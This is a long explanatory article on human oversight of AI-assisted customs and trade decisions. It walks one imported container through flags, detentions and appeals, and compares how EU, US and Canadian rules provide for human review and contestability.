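# Human Review of AI Decisions in International Trade, and the Right to Contest Them

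## Automated decisions in trade and the place of the human

Goods that cross a border need clearance from the customs authority on the other side. The importer or its customs broker declares what the goods are, where they come from and what they are worth. Customs then works out the duty and decides whether to let the goods in. Customs authorities process more than a billion declarations a year, according to a World Customs Organization figure in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026). That is too many for staff to read closely, and authorities increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose which declarations need attention and propose what to do about them.

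The World Customs Organization's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), published without the organisation's formal approval, lists risk assessment, fraud detection, document checks and the reading of X-ray scans among the uses of AI. It says officers should review and validate what the software recommends. This is commonly called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before an automated output takes effect. That person is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from the output is an override. The term doesn't specify how much time or power the reviewer has. One reviewer may have an hour and the power to reopen the whole file, while another may have thirty seconds and only a button to press.

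### One container, from declaration to appeal

Suppose a small American company buys a container of desk lamps with built-in loudspeakers from a factory in Vietnam. The steps here follow US law; other countries use much the same sequence, with different names and deadlines.

The declaration states a shipment's contents, quantity, route, maker and responsible party, according to the customs broker GHY's *U.S. Customs Entry Process & Lifecycle*. Customs uses it to decide whether to review the paperwork, examine the shipment or release it. Software does the initial screening. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Supply Chain Management* (2025), a set of slides for other Pacific customs services, lists AI that finds unusual patterns in trade data, predicts smuggling attempts and helps to target inspections, as well as automated clearance for "trusted traders".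 Targeting software usually produces a risk score, and a high score becomes a flag, an automated output that marks a shipment, party or declaration as suspect.

The next step is to assign the tariff code, which fixes the rate of duty. The Harmonized System, the international catalogue of goods, has roughly 5,000 commodity groups, and its six-digit codes are the same worldwide. National administrations add their own digits, and the United States uses ten in total. Legal notes to the catalogue's sections and chapters determine whether the importer's product is a lamp or a loudspeaker, and software can now work through them. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow* describes a working system for Chinese codes that reaches its answer in stages and prints the relevant note at each one, so that an officer or a trader can check the steps separately. *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark for language models on American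 codes, measures six-digit and ten-digit accuracy separately, because a model can get the international digits right and still miss the American ones.

Origin can matter more than the code. If the Vietnamese factory does little more than assemble Chinese parts, customs may treat the lamps as Chinese and charge duty accordingly. Transshipment means moving goods through a third country, which is illegal when the trader does it to hide their origin and avoid duty. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) reports that US enforcers now use AI against this illegal practice. Much of the evidence concerns whole trade flows. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement* reported that an economist at the Coalition for a Prosperous America estimated that nearly a fifth of the Chinese trade that had left the US market in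 a year showed signs of returning under another country's label. Such a pattern can help customs decide where to investigate, but it does not establish where one factory's lamps come from.

Customs also checks prices, since duty is usually a percentage of value. In Morocco, investigators used AI and other risk-analysis tools to find imports whose invoice prices differed from reference values for similar goods, according to iAfrica's *Morocco's Customs AI Audits $65m in Imports, Recovers $5m in Undervaluation*. Officials then compared the invoices with customs databases, foreign customs data and suppliers' prices. The article, which relies on unnamed sources, says audits of about $65 million of imports brought in about $5 million in duties, fines and related charges. A price comparison can thus lead to a penalty as well as a higher bill, but a price gap does not show whether the importer lied,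 made a mistake or got a good deal.

Suppose the lamps are flagged. The port director may examine whatever packages he or she thinks necessary to determine duty and compliance, under the eCFR, the government's online version of federal regulations. Once the importer has presented the goods for examination, customs has five working days to release or detain them. If it detains them or lets the five days run out, it must send a notice within another five working days, under the Code of Federal Regulations. The notice must give the specific reason for the detention, its expected length, the tests or inquiries planned and any information that would speed up the process, as customs explained in the Federal Register (1999).

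Under the definitions in the eCFR, any release of goods before "liquidation", the final calculation of the duty, is conditional. The importer files an entry summary and pays estimated duty about ten days after release, and liquidation normally follows 314 days after entry, according to *Clearing Customs*, a chapter in a legal handbook. Until then, customs can revise the bill. It recovered about $35 billion through reviews of entry summaries in fiscal 2025, up from $667.6 million the year before, SupplyChainBrain reported. The increase coincided with new tariffs and tougher enforcement, so it does not measure AI's contribution.

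An importer who disagrees can file a protest, the formal appeal to customs. Under the eCFR, the importer must file within 180 days of liquidation or of certain other decisions. Importers can protest decisions on value, tariff classification, the amount of duty and exclusion of the goods, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Customs Protest Primer*. Under the U.S. Code, most of these decisions become final without a protest, even if they rest on a clerical error.

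Outside customs, licensing offices can use similar software to rank export applications for controlled goods, such as weapons or advanced chips, and to identify buyers who might divert them. Banks, carriers and brokers use such software to check the names in a deal against government sanctions lists, and a close match can stop the payment or the shipment.

### When a flag delays the goods

An adverse decision harms the trader, for example through a detention, a higher duty, a penalty or a refused licence. A flag alone only triggers a closer look. Lithuanian customs separates the two clearly. Its X-ray system, DIRVA, gives each truck or railway wagon a percentage risk score, draws a box around anything suspicious and ranks the vehicles. An analyst always decides whether to inspect, according to *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study. After an inspection, customs records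 the result in the system, where analysts can use it to judge the software's performance. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) makes the same distinction. It presents its risk score for trade in ozone-depleting chemicals as a "first-pass" filter for experts, and describes the risk measured as statistical, not as confirmation of wrongdoing.

When a score sends the container for examination, the lamp importer is already paying, even though on paper there is nothing to complain of. US rules generally make the importer pay to prepare and transport goods for examination. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, handing over a closed container does not count as presenting the goods inside it, so a flagged container can wait in the yard before the five-day period starts. If the lamps were for a holiday sale, the sale may be over by the time an officer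 finds nothing wrong. Nobody has made a decision against the importer, so there may be nothing to appeal.

Delay can also become a refusal. If customs neither releases nor seizes detained goods within 30 days of their presentation, or within a longer period that the law allows, the law treats them as excluded. In a case before the U.S. Court of International Trade, customs had detained goods, giving the reason as "[f]urther analysis needed". The importer counted 30 days, treated the goods as excluded and protested. This can happen with or without software, but if an automated flag starts the process and no officer finishes it, the importer receives an adverse decision that no person made.

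This problem has already arisen in migration law. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) classifies uses of software that stop short of a final decision. "Automated triage" distributes cases among staff, "automated suspicion" marks people for investigation, and "automated evidence" supplies proof of a fact on which the decision depends. The British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk. It defended the tool by saying that it only allocated applications, but applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. Another Home Office tool flagged suspected sham marriages, and couples then faced interviews, house visits or a delay of up to seventy days.

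Palmiotto's categories of suspicion and evidence fit customs decisions well, though the comparison is limited because a late container does less harm than a raid on a couple's home. A risk score for the lamps is suspicion. A table of reference prices also starts as suspicion, but it becomes evidence the importer must answer once customs relies on it to raise the declared value.

### Where a person can stand

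People can enter the process at several points, and one system may use all of them. Officials can design the rules, deciding which data feed the score, how high it must be to trigger an inspection, and which errors matter most, a role known in the literature as being "in command". They can approve each case, as the Lithuanian analysts do. They can supervise the system as a whole, checking error rates and intervening only when necessary, which is known as being "on the loop". They can also hear challenges afterwards, as an official does when deciding a protest. When a system runs with no intervention, the human is "out of the loop".

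Authorities often require a person only for unfavourable decisions. Software can clear trusted traders on its own, for example. Palmiotto describes the same principle in the European Union's plans for its travel authorisation system for visa-free visitors. If the check finds nothing, the system approves the application automatically. A hit sends the application to an official, and only an official can refuse it. This spares reviewers the easy cases, but it also means that they see a case only after the software has marked it as suspicious.

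We can know where the reviewer stands without knowing how much the reviewer can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer a precise way to examine this second question. They borrow the "oracle machine" from the theory of computation, an abstract computer that runs a fixed program but can pause at certain points, query an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the software is the program and the reviewer is the outside source. A question counts as a "real query" only if the program can branch at that point and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. Asking an officer the colour of the lamps' packaging is not a real query if no tariff code depends on it.

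Write *x* for the declaration, *T* for the program and *f* for the reviewer's answers. Three arrangements follow.

- **Trivial monitoring.** The program asks no real queries, so the outcome is simply *T(x)*, whoever the reviewer is. For the lamps, the software computes one tariff code and one duty bill. The officer can send the bill or stop it, but cannot enter another code.
- **Endpoint action.** The program turns the declaration into a single question *q(x)* and the reviewer's answer *f(q(x))* is the outcome. The officer sees the lamp code and the loudspeaker code, with the duty under each, and picks one. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
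- **Involved interaction.** The program asks a question, computes further with the answer and asks another that depends on it, with no limit fixed in advance. Does the speaker work when the light is off? If so, which part accounts for most of the cost? Does the factory's parts list support a Vietnamese origin, or should customs ask for more records? This is a Turing reduction.

A customs decision does not fit the scheme neatly. Chiodo and colleagues do not count the power to stop the machine as a real choice, because stopping produces no output. At a port, stopping may well produce one. If an officer declines to confirm a proposed detention and the container is therefore released, the officer has chosen between two outcomes, and the arrangement is an endpoint action. If the refusal only leaves the container in the yard, accruing storage charges, until someone else looks at the file, the arrangement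 is trivial monitoring.

If a program asks the officer twenty yes-or-no questions from a list fixed beforehand, the exchange is close to one choice from a menu of 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, even though it can look deeply interactive. Chiodo and colleagues grant that the twenty questions are much easier for a human. A clear explanation does not change the type of human involvement either. The staged system for Chinese tariff codes lets an officer audit every step, but if the officer's view never alters the next step, the officer is a well-informed monitor.

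An arrangement can also change from one type to another without anyone redesigning it. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of SCHUFA, a German agency that sold credit scores to banks. The banks formally made the lending decisions, which looks like an endpoint action, but the EU's Court of Justice found that they relied on the score so heavily that the score itself was the automated decision. The same change has happened when a customs officer orders an examination for every score above 80 and releases everything below it, since a one-line rule could replace the officer. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. Another is lack of time. Lithuanian analysts have up to 30 minutes for a train of around 60 wagons, or about half a minute per wagon if they look at every one.

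Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because each real query opens the process to inspection and gives the reviewer another chance to catch a mistake. They concede that the more the two sides exchange, the harder it becomes to establish whose contribution caused a bad outcome. Importers may still benefit on balance, since a record of questions and answers at least shows them where to object. It is hard to see how customs could do this for a billion declarations. The typology also measures only what a reviewer could change. Meaningful review needs a person with the authority, competence, time and information to change the outcome. An officer can still rubber-stamp a real query, adding no information and leaving outcomes no more accurate than they would be without review.

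### Contesting the outcome

The importer sees the process from outside and may never learn which type it was. The importer therefore depends on contestability, the practical ability of an affected party to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. They found no agreement on what contestability is, but broad agreement that its purpose is to protect individuals and that it requires the same processes as a challenge to a human decision.

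They also distinguish it from "recourse", the ability to get a different result from a model by changing the inputs. The two are easy to confuse in trade. The chief executive of Tru Identity, a compliance-software company working with US customs, told Bloomberg that importers must "level up or be considered high risk". An importer who buys the same analytics as customs and adjusts future declarations accordingly has recourse, but this doesn't help release the lamps already in the yard or correct any mistake the software made about them.

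Due process is the legal duty to give notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond, before or after an adverse decision. It supports contestability but does not guarantee it. Lyons and colleagues cite cases in which American states used algorithms and failed to tell people that a decision existed, explained it poorly or did not say how to appeal. Even when an authority meets these requirements, cost and time can keep people from going to court. The lamp importer may receive a notice on time, with only "further analysis needed" as the reason, and find that a lawyer costs more than the duty. The importer is also a company, a legal person that has rights and duties in law but is not a human being, and some protections against automated decisions cover only human beings.

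There are four main views on what role people should have in automated trade decisions. The first is that an official should be responsible for every adverse decision, because only a person can weigh the circumstances and answer for the result. The second is that human discretion should be reduced, because software applies rules faster and more evenly than officers, who tire, disagree with one another and sometimes take bribes. Sceptics of both views hold that oversight rules give false assurance, because reviewers often cannot catch the errors and their presence makes a flawed system look safe. The fourth view is that software should decide routine cases, with human review reserved for those in which a trader requests it.

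## What the law requires, and whom it protects

An importer who wants a person to review a customs decision needs a law that requires it. The European Union's AI Act and data protection law contain detailed rules on human review, but these mostly concern decisions about individuals. EU customs law does cover companies, and its newest version has customs authorities choose what to inspect mainly by automated analysis. The United States and Canada rely on instructions to their own agencies. Suppose the container of lamps is going to a small company in Rotterdam instead of one in America, and software flags it on arrival.

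### What the AI Act asks of a reviewer

The AI Act applies most of its duties to systems it classes as "high-risk". Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the body that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or reverse what it proposes. Providers must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. These duties concern what reviewers are able to do, so a system can comply with Article 14 even if its reviewers never override it. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

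Article 26 applies to the deployer, the body using the system, which here would be customs. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the "necessary support". Together, Articles 14 and 26 come close to requiring meaningful review because they cover authority, competence and information, but neither mentions time. A customs authority that gave its analysts half a minute per railway wagon could claim to comply, though an analyst could reply that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job. Article 26 also requires the deployer to tell natural persons (human beings) when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

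Under Article 86, an affected person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not entitle the person to a new decision. It says "affected person" without adding "natural", so a company could argue that it qualifies, for instance because a wrong duty bill interferes with its property.

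### Whether customs software is high-risk

None of this helps the Rotterdam company unless the customs software is high-risk. For software of this kind, that depends on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and border control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 59*, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory preamble, systems "specifically intended to be used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities" should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. Law enforcement would otherwise seem the natural category for a tool that looks for false declarations.

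The recital excludes customs tools from only one category, so in principle they could still be high-risk under another. The World Customs Organization has said that customs risk tools "could" be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, leave little room for that view. They treat the list in Annex III as exhaustive and use a customs risk management system as their example of something outside the law-enforcement heading. In the example, officers use the system's output to judge how likely goods are to break rules on food safety, intellectual property, product safety or waste. The Commission regards this as flagging possible non-compliance rather than detecting crime, and it treats import, export and transit procedures as administrative. A risk score for the lamps, or a proposed tariff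 code, would therefore fall outside that heading.

The other headings don't fit goods either. The migration and border control heading covers tools such as lie detectors, risk assessments of people seeking to enter, and help with visa applications. The essential services heading covers individuals' benefits, credit and insurance, along with emergency calls. The justice heading covers software that assists judges, and its title doesn't limit it to cases about individuals. If the Rotterdam company sued over its duty bill, the AI Act might therefore regulate the court's software but not the customs software that produced the bill.

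Customs authorities in some member states also investigate crimes, and the draft guidelines then treat them as law enforcement authorities. What matters is the task, whatever the body is called. But even a criminal case is no guarantee of coverage, because a system must also match one of five uses:

- assessing the risk that a natural person will become a victim of crime
- serving as a polygraph or similar tool
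- evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution
- assessing the risk that a natural person will offend or reoffend
- profiling natural persons while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime

Most of these items concern human beings, so if investigators suspected the lamp company of fraud and used AI to rank companies by risk, the tool would probably still fall outside them. If they used AI to judge whether the factory's invoices were genuine, the item on evidence would seem to apply, because its wording does not depend on who the suspect is. The World Customs Organization's "could" is right in this narrow sense.

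The line between administrative and criminal matters is also open to argument, because national labels don't always settle it. The European Commission notes that, for offences that EU law does not regulate, EU courts can look beyond the label to the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A heavy customs fine that a member state calls administrative might therefore count as criminal. An authority also can't escape the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess parts that jointly influence an individual decision as one system. This could matter to a customs authority that feeds the same risk scores to its port officers and its fraud investigators.

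In the draft, the Commission holds that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. A provider therefore cannot make a high-risk system low-risk just by requiring an officer to approve its output. The officer's role can count towards an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but never when the system profiles natural persons. The same reasoning works against importers. If customs removed every officer from a tool that selects goods for inspection, the tool would still not be high-risk, because its purpose would be the same. The Act requires human oversight for the uses on its list and leaves the rest to other laws.

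Some duties apply outside the high-risk class. The Act used to oblige every provider and deployer to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", which would have included customs officers using risk scores. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law, softened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of staff's AI literacy. The same law acknowledges that risk-scoring tools for permits and licences can be biased and restrict people's rights even when they are not high-risk. It lets users of these tools process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct the bias. It does not require a reviewer for such tools, including those that handle exporters' licence applications.

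The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by EU safety law. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Customs investigators who already use a high-risk tool may therefore have almost four more years to comply.

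The amending law did not change Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. The Act's general starting date also stayed at 2 August 2026, as *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms. The right therefore began on schedule, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A person who asked for an explanation today could well face a dispute over whether the right had started.

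### Data protection and the company importer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Customs would most likely rely on such a law, so even an importer whom the GDPR protects could not count on all three of those rights.

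The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) made it harder for an authority to avoid the word "solely" by having an officer agree with every automated result. A bank had refused a woman a loan after she received a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information. The Court saw a gap in protection, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing. It held that the score itself counts as the decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

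The customs officer who examines everything above a score of 80 would meet that test. If the judgment carries over from credit to customs, an officer's approval without real review would not take the process outside Article 22. The article may still not apply, because a two-day examination may not affect someone significantly, as a refused loan clearly does. The argument for applying it gets stronger as the delay gets longer, and it is strongest where the score leads to a detention or a higher bill.

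The lamp company cannot make that argument, because the GDPR protects personal data, which the glossary at artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A customs file mostly contains information about goods and companies, such as the tariff code, price, route, factory and importer. The GDPR protects the director's name if it appears in the file, but the duty bill is a decision about the company. Most goods are imported under company names, so Article 22 does not cover most importers.

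A sole trader, who runs a business without forming a company, is a natural person. Suppose one neighbour trades under her own name and another through a company. They could import the same lamps from the same factory, get the same score and have the same officer approve both detentions without reading either file, yet only the sole trader could invoke Article 22. The reason for the difference is that data protection grew out of concern for privacy and personal autonomy, which companies don't have in the same sense, and that customs law gives companies appeals of their own. But that reason is weaker for a company with one employee, because its owner bears the loss personally.

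The AI Act may not always protect even sole traders. The European Commission counts them as natural persons, but in one example from its draft, a system that calculates a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. Customs risk scores draw heavily on business data. The draft also excludes systems intended only for companies from every listed use that refers to natural persons.

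The *Digital Omnibus on AI* changed the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation safety and machinery, but not Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill that would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The bill would make it easier to rely on the contract exception, even where a human could have taken the decision. It would keep the reference to the "data subject", so it would not extend the article's protection to companies. Britain, which inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, has already replaced it with looser rules that rely more on review at the person's request.

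### Automation in the new customs code

This limit does not apply in customs law. The Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text of the new Union Customs Code that went to Parliament for its final vote, defines "person" to cover human beings, companies and certain associations. It defines a "customs decision" as any act under customs legislation that rules on a particular case and has legal effects for the persons concerned. A duty bill for the lamp company fits that definition whether an officer or a computer calculated it.

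The code is now law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on it on 26 March 2026, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported. Parliament gave final approval on 16 September, according to Eunews (2026), and EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026) records its publication three days later. The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026) reported on 21 September that the reform was in force. Most of its provisions apply only after 12 months, as Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026) explains, so the old code governs most imports until September 2027.

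Under the reform, traders will eventually supply their data to a single EU platform, the Customs Data Hub, instead of filing declarations with national systems. The hub opens for online sales to consumers in July 2028. Other traders may use it from March 2031, and all traders must use it from March 2034. A new EU Customs Authority in Lille will analyse risks for the whole Union. According to the Council of the EU's *Modernising the EU customs union*, the authority should have around 250 staff, and 4.6 billion parcels worth less than €150 each entered the EU in 2024. That is more than 18 million parcels for each member of staff. Even though national authorities will do most of the work, people could only ever look at a tiny share of the parcels.

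The code requires authorities to base their decisions about which goods and traders face further measures "primarily on automated risk analysis", and its definition of risk analysis includes AI. The Council of the EU divides the process into stages, at least one of which needs no person. In the case of the lamps, software might detect that the factory buys most of its parts in China and produce a "risk signal". The next stage is a finding that the risk is or is not present, which the code allows to rest "on an automatic process or on further human assessment". The EU authority or a national one can then issue a "control recommendation" to inspect the container. Finally, the national authority takes a "control decision" on whether the inspection goes ahead. The definition attributes that decision to the authority and does not mention an officer.

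Under another provision, an authority's acts remain its own when it uses the Data Hub's functions, "even if they have been automated". The preamble adds that an authority has still adopted a measure if its part was limited to electronic communication through the hub, as if the hub had acted on its behalf. The lamp importer therefore knows whom to challenge, and customs cannot answer the challenge by blaming the system. But the provision does not require anyone at the authority to have read the file. Some countries' laws go further and let a computer act in an officer's place.

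Officers keep the power to depart from a recommendation, but the code could discourage a busy officer from using it. A national authority that doesn't follow a control recommendation must explain why to the EU authority, under a principle the code calls "comply or explain". According to the preamble, the explanation should give "compelling reasons". An authority that follows the recommendation owes no explanation, and it can also order any extra inspection it considers necessary. So letting the lamps through against a recommendation creates paperwork that inspecting them does not.

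There are still arguments for the rule. The EU's Court of Auditors has criticised uneven customs controls, and traders can exploit a port that ignores warnings. A written explanation for each departure would also create a record of overrides, which could reveal where the risk analysis goes wrong. Under the code, the EU authority must limit the number of recommendations when an office lacks the resources to follow them. The Commission has yet to write the detailed rules. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether two sentences count as an explanation and whether anyone studies the explanations afterwards.

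Under the code, goods count as released if customs has not selected them for control after a reasonable period, which the Commission will set. This is more favourable to traders than the American 30-day rule on detained goods. But if the authority misses the deadline for deciding a trader's application, such as one for an authorisation, the application counts as refused, and the trader can appeal.

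When customs finds that some goods break the rules, it must also assess whether goods in other consignments present a similar risk. If they do, it may treat them as non-compliant and refuse to release them unless the importer proves that they comply. For example, if customs finds unsafe wiring in one container of lamps and software links that container to three more, the importer may have to prove that the lamps in those three comply, even though no officer has inspected them. The Commission still has to set the criteria for "similar risk", which will determine how much of this assessment software can do.

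Importers may be present when customs examines goods or takes samples. If customs examines only part of a consignment and applies the result to the rest, the importer may ask for a further examination. The old code, which applies for now, also gives importers a right to be heard before most unfavourable decisions. Companies have these rights as much as individuals do. But the rights concern the goods and the decision, so they are less useful to an importer who wants to challenge the score that led to the process.

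That score will be on file, because authorities must record every risk signal, recommendation, control decision and result in the Data Hub. The company's access covers data that it sent, that others sent for it, or that is addressed to it, which would not normally include a risk signal about the company. Individuals have a right under the GDPR to see data about themselves, but authorities may restrict it case by case when access would jeopardise an investigation or a control. Importers will therefore struggle to see the records that would best show whether a person reviewed the flag.

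The customs code requires any AI in the Data Hub to comply with the AI Act, but Articles 14 and 26 of that Act still do not apply to customs risk tools as long as those tools are not high-risk. The AI Act leaves these tools to other laws, and the customs code, the law most likely to cover them, refers back to the AI Act.

### Instructions to agencies in the United States and Canada

For goods imported into the United States, the relevant document is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025. Its stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to government services and public safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate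 them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

The definition of high-impact AI covers effects on "an individual or entity", which would include a company, but the instruction on appeals refers only to individuals. An importer can still file a customs protest, and agencies may use existing appeal routes for decisions that involve AI.

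A targeting tool less clearly meets the definition. A score that sends the lamps for examination is a principal basis for the examination, but customs could argue that the officer's findings are the basis for any duty or penalty. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses and mark those they consider high-impact, so the Department of Homeland Security, which includes customs, decides whether the stricter rules apply to a particular trade tool. An importer who disagrees with the classification has no obvious way to contest it, because the memorandum instructs agencies and is not a statute that gives traders rights.

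Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, bases its scope on the decision rather than the technology. It covers systems that federal bodies use to make or support administrative decisions, except national security systems. Before using a system, the body must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The level depends on how serious and lasting the effects are and how easily the body could reverse them. These include effects on the economic interests of "entities" as well as people.

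At the two lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision. Clients must also be told how they can challenge a decision. This approach makes sense for duty bills. If customs charges the lamp importer too much, it can refund the money with interest, so a fully automated bill might qualify for a lower level. A long detention is harder to undo, because a refund can't make up for missed holiday sales. But the body using the system fills in the questionnaire, and it may consider a detention easily reversible because it can always release the goods.

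### The regimes side by side

The table shows how each regime would treat a routine customs decision about goods, such as a flag, a detention or a duty bill.

| Regime | Duty | Who is protected | Are goods decisions covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers make oversight possible, and deployers assign competent people with authority to it | People whom high-risk systems affect; many listed uses concern natural persons only | Generally no. Some tools for criminal investigations are covered, from December 2027 |
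| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Any "affected person", arguably including a company | Only if the system is high-risk, so rarely |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to exceptions and safeguards | Natural persons, including sole traders | For a sole trader, possibly. For a company, no |
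| New Union Customs Code | Authorities answer for automated acts and explain departures from control recommendations; human assessment of a risk signal is optional | Natural and legal persons | Yes, mostly from September 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies provide oversight, human review and appeals for high-impact AI | Individuals and entities in the definition, individuals in the instruction on appeals | Only if the agency classes the tool as high-impact |
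| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A human makes the final decision at the two higher impact levels; clients learn how to challenge decisions at every level | Individuals and businesses | Yes, except for national security systems, but a human is required only at the higher levels |

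## The case for an official behind every adverse decision

Much of customs law lets an authority detain a company's goods even if no officer has read the file. Those who want an official behind every adverse decision think this is wrong. They accept that software can search and rank declarations, draft decisions, and release goods on its own. But an adverse decision uses public power against someone, so they want a person who can refuse to make it and must answer for it afterwards.

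### What customs authorities have said

The World Customs Organization's 2025 report on AI sets out this view in detail, though China Customs funded the report and it does not necessarily reflect the organisation's position. It describes AI systems as "advisory tools". Officers check the output against the law, make the decision and are legally accountable for it. They also supply context, such as a geopolitical event that explains an odd shipment. Because neural networks work as "black boxes", an officer has to be able to explain to a trader or a court why customs acted. Customs can also use officers' feedback to retrain the software.

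The report qualifies its advice by saying that human validation needs "a robust integrity policy" against bias and corruption. An officer who can dismiss a flag could be bribed to do so. Officers are responsible for decisions, but liability when AI contributes to a bad one "remains an open question". The report recommends leaving routine tasks to AI so that officers can focus on complex cases, but it does not say whether a small, routine penalty counts as a routine task.

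American officials use the same language. U.S. Customs and Border Protection held its annual trade summit in Dallas on 8–10 September 2026 (*Revised Date for the 2026 Trade and Cargo Security Summit*, 2026). Officials described using AI to find sudden changes in shipment volumes, suppliers, routes and production capacity, according to Mondaq (2026). Officials and industry speakers repeatedly used the phrase "human in the loop" to mean that people should review what AI produces, understand the data and legal authority behind its answers, and be able to validate them. An importer who checks a chatbot's tariff code against the legal notes meets this definition. That is good practice, but it is a much weaker commitment than promising that an officer will decide every penalty.

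No customs authority seems to have published a rule requiring an officer to make every adverse decision. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax and customs authority, comes close by stating in its privacy notice that its use of AI "does not replace human judgement", according to Tax Journal's *HMRC update privacy notice*. But the notice covers all of HMRC's work, and the same update added circumstances in which HMRC may make automated decisions. In February 2025 a Treasury minister, James Murray, told Parliament that all of HMRC's compliance tools keep a "human in the loop", according to Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025). HMRC has also said that someone with tax expertise will review and sign off any decisions in its AI-assisted tax reviews, according to TechRound's *AI handling UK fraud tax return errors*. These are statements of policy about tax, and an importer would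 struggle to enforce them against a customs officer.

### Authority, reasons and blame

The argument for the view has four premises:

1. The law gives the power to impose a duty or penalty to an office-holder, so the office-holder must be the one to use it.
2. Someone must be able to give the trader reasons.
3. If the reasons are bad, someone must take the blame.
4. Some cases are unusual, and it takes judgement to deal with them.

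Each premise supports some human involvement, but perhaps not human involvement in every case. For example, a customs authority could have one director who is accountable for a million automated bills.

British lawyers have examined the premise about authority as it applies to tax, where the problem is much the same. *Artificial intelligence in automated decision making in tax administration* (2024) covers the use of AI for decisions that involve discretion, including penalties. The paper counts a decision as automated if software makes any part of it without human intervention, even if an official reviews the result later. Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration*, which discusses the paper, explains that the legal framework dates from a time when human officers made most decisions. The framework does not properly provide for AI to set the amount of certain penalties, so it is doubtful whether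 AI can lawfully set them.

This matters more for penalties than for duty. Once customs has settled the code, value and origin of the lamps, calculating the duty is arithmetic, but a penalty often depends on what the importer knew or intended. At the Dallas summit, officials stressed that they were targeting people who deliberately exploit the system, not those who make ordinary clerical mistakes. If a statute lets an officer reduce a penalty for an honest mistake, a program that charges everyone the same amount has not exercised that discretion. Under such a statute, the premise does require a human in every case.

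But a legislature can change the statute, and the EU's new customs code already treats automated acts as the authority's own. The premise about authority therefore shows only who may decide under existing law. Anyone who wants to keep that law needs another reason.

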